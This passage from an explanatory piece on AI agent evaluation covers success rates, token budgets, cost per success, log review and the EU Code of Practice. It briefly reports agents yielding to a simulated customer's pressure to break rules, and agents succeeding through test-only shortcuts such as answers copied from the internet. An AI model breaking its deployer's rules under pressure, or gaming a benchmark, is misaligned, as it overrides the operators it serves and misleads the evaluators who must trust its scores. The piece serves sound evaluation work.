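The corrected score still left out how often an agent gives in when a customer presses it to break the rules, which an airline would want to know before letting it issue refunds. The simulated customer applied this pressure on 13 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores for five successes in a row.

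Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeds matters because a benchmark is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and success through a shortcut that works only in the test predicts very little. They are replying to the objection that only results matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. Their argument is convincing for answers copied from the internet, but less convincing for a messy, legitimate search, which can work just as well outside the test. The logs can help evaluators distinguish the two and see whether an agent with nine failed steps was testing ideas or repeating itself.

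Reading logs also takes money and judgment. A long attempt can run to millions of tokens, so evaluators usually have to use another language model to read it, and that model can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues think reading a few logs closely is generally worth more than extra runs, and they recommend having people check a sample of the model's conclusions.

### What evaluators report

Many evaluators still publish a single success rate, often without a token limit. Kapoor and colleagues note that evaluations also rarely report costs, although these vary widely between agents. Their leaderboard plots accuracy against dollars and tokens for nine models on nine benchmarks. On one benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 each scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

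AISI goes further by reporting reach and reliability at each token budget it tests, which helps readers distinguish an agent that can't do a task from one that ran out of tokens. It is also working on its "minimum informative budget" and trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

Under Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should match their elicitation to both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. For B, that could mean two very different scores. An attacker who can check results automatically has an 88% chance of at least one success for $20, while a company that needs three correct results in a row has a 0.1% chance.

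Under the Code, developers should also give evaluators enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. The suggested time for evaluating most of the risks it covers is at least 20 working days. But its elicitation requirements don't specify a number of tokens or attempts, so two developers could follow them and still publish scores that aren't comparable.

Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that developers who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act, which gives them a strong incentive to sign. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement starts in August 2026.

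The main objection to more detailed reporting is its cost. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each, but AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Measuring a low success rate also takes many runs. If an evaluator ran B 100 times and saw ten successes, B's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, and its cost per success from about $6 to $20. The runs would cost $100, and having a person check them would cost another $1,500.

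To plot a capability curve, an evaluator only has to run the agent at the largest budget, because one long run also shows whether the agent had succeeded by each smaller budget. Pass^k needs at least k runs of every task, and the evaluator can calculate pass@k and cost per success from the same records.

Comparability is harder to fix. Kapoor and colleagues found earlier tests of at least four of their models with the same harness on only two of their nine benchmarks. They also found that some companies replace a model without changing its name, so a rerun may not test the same system. Price changes can also alter an agent's cost per success even if its performance stays the same. If evaluators publish token counts alongside dollar costs, as Kapoor and colleagues do, others can recalculate the cost at current prices.
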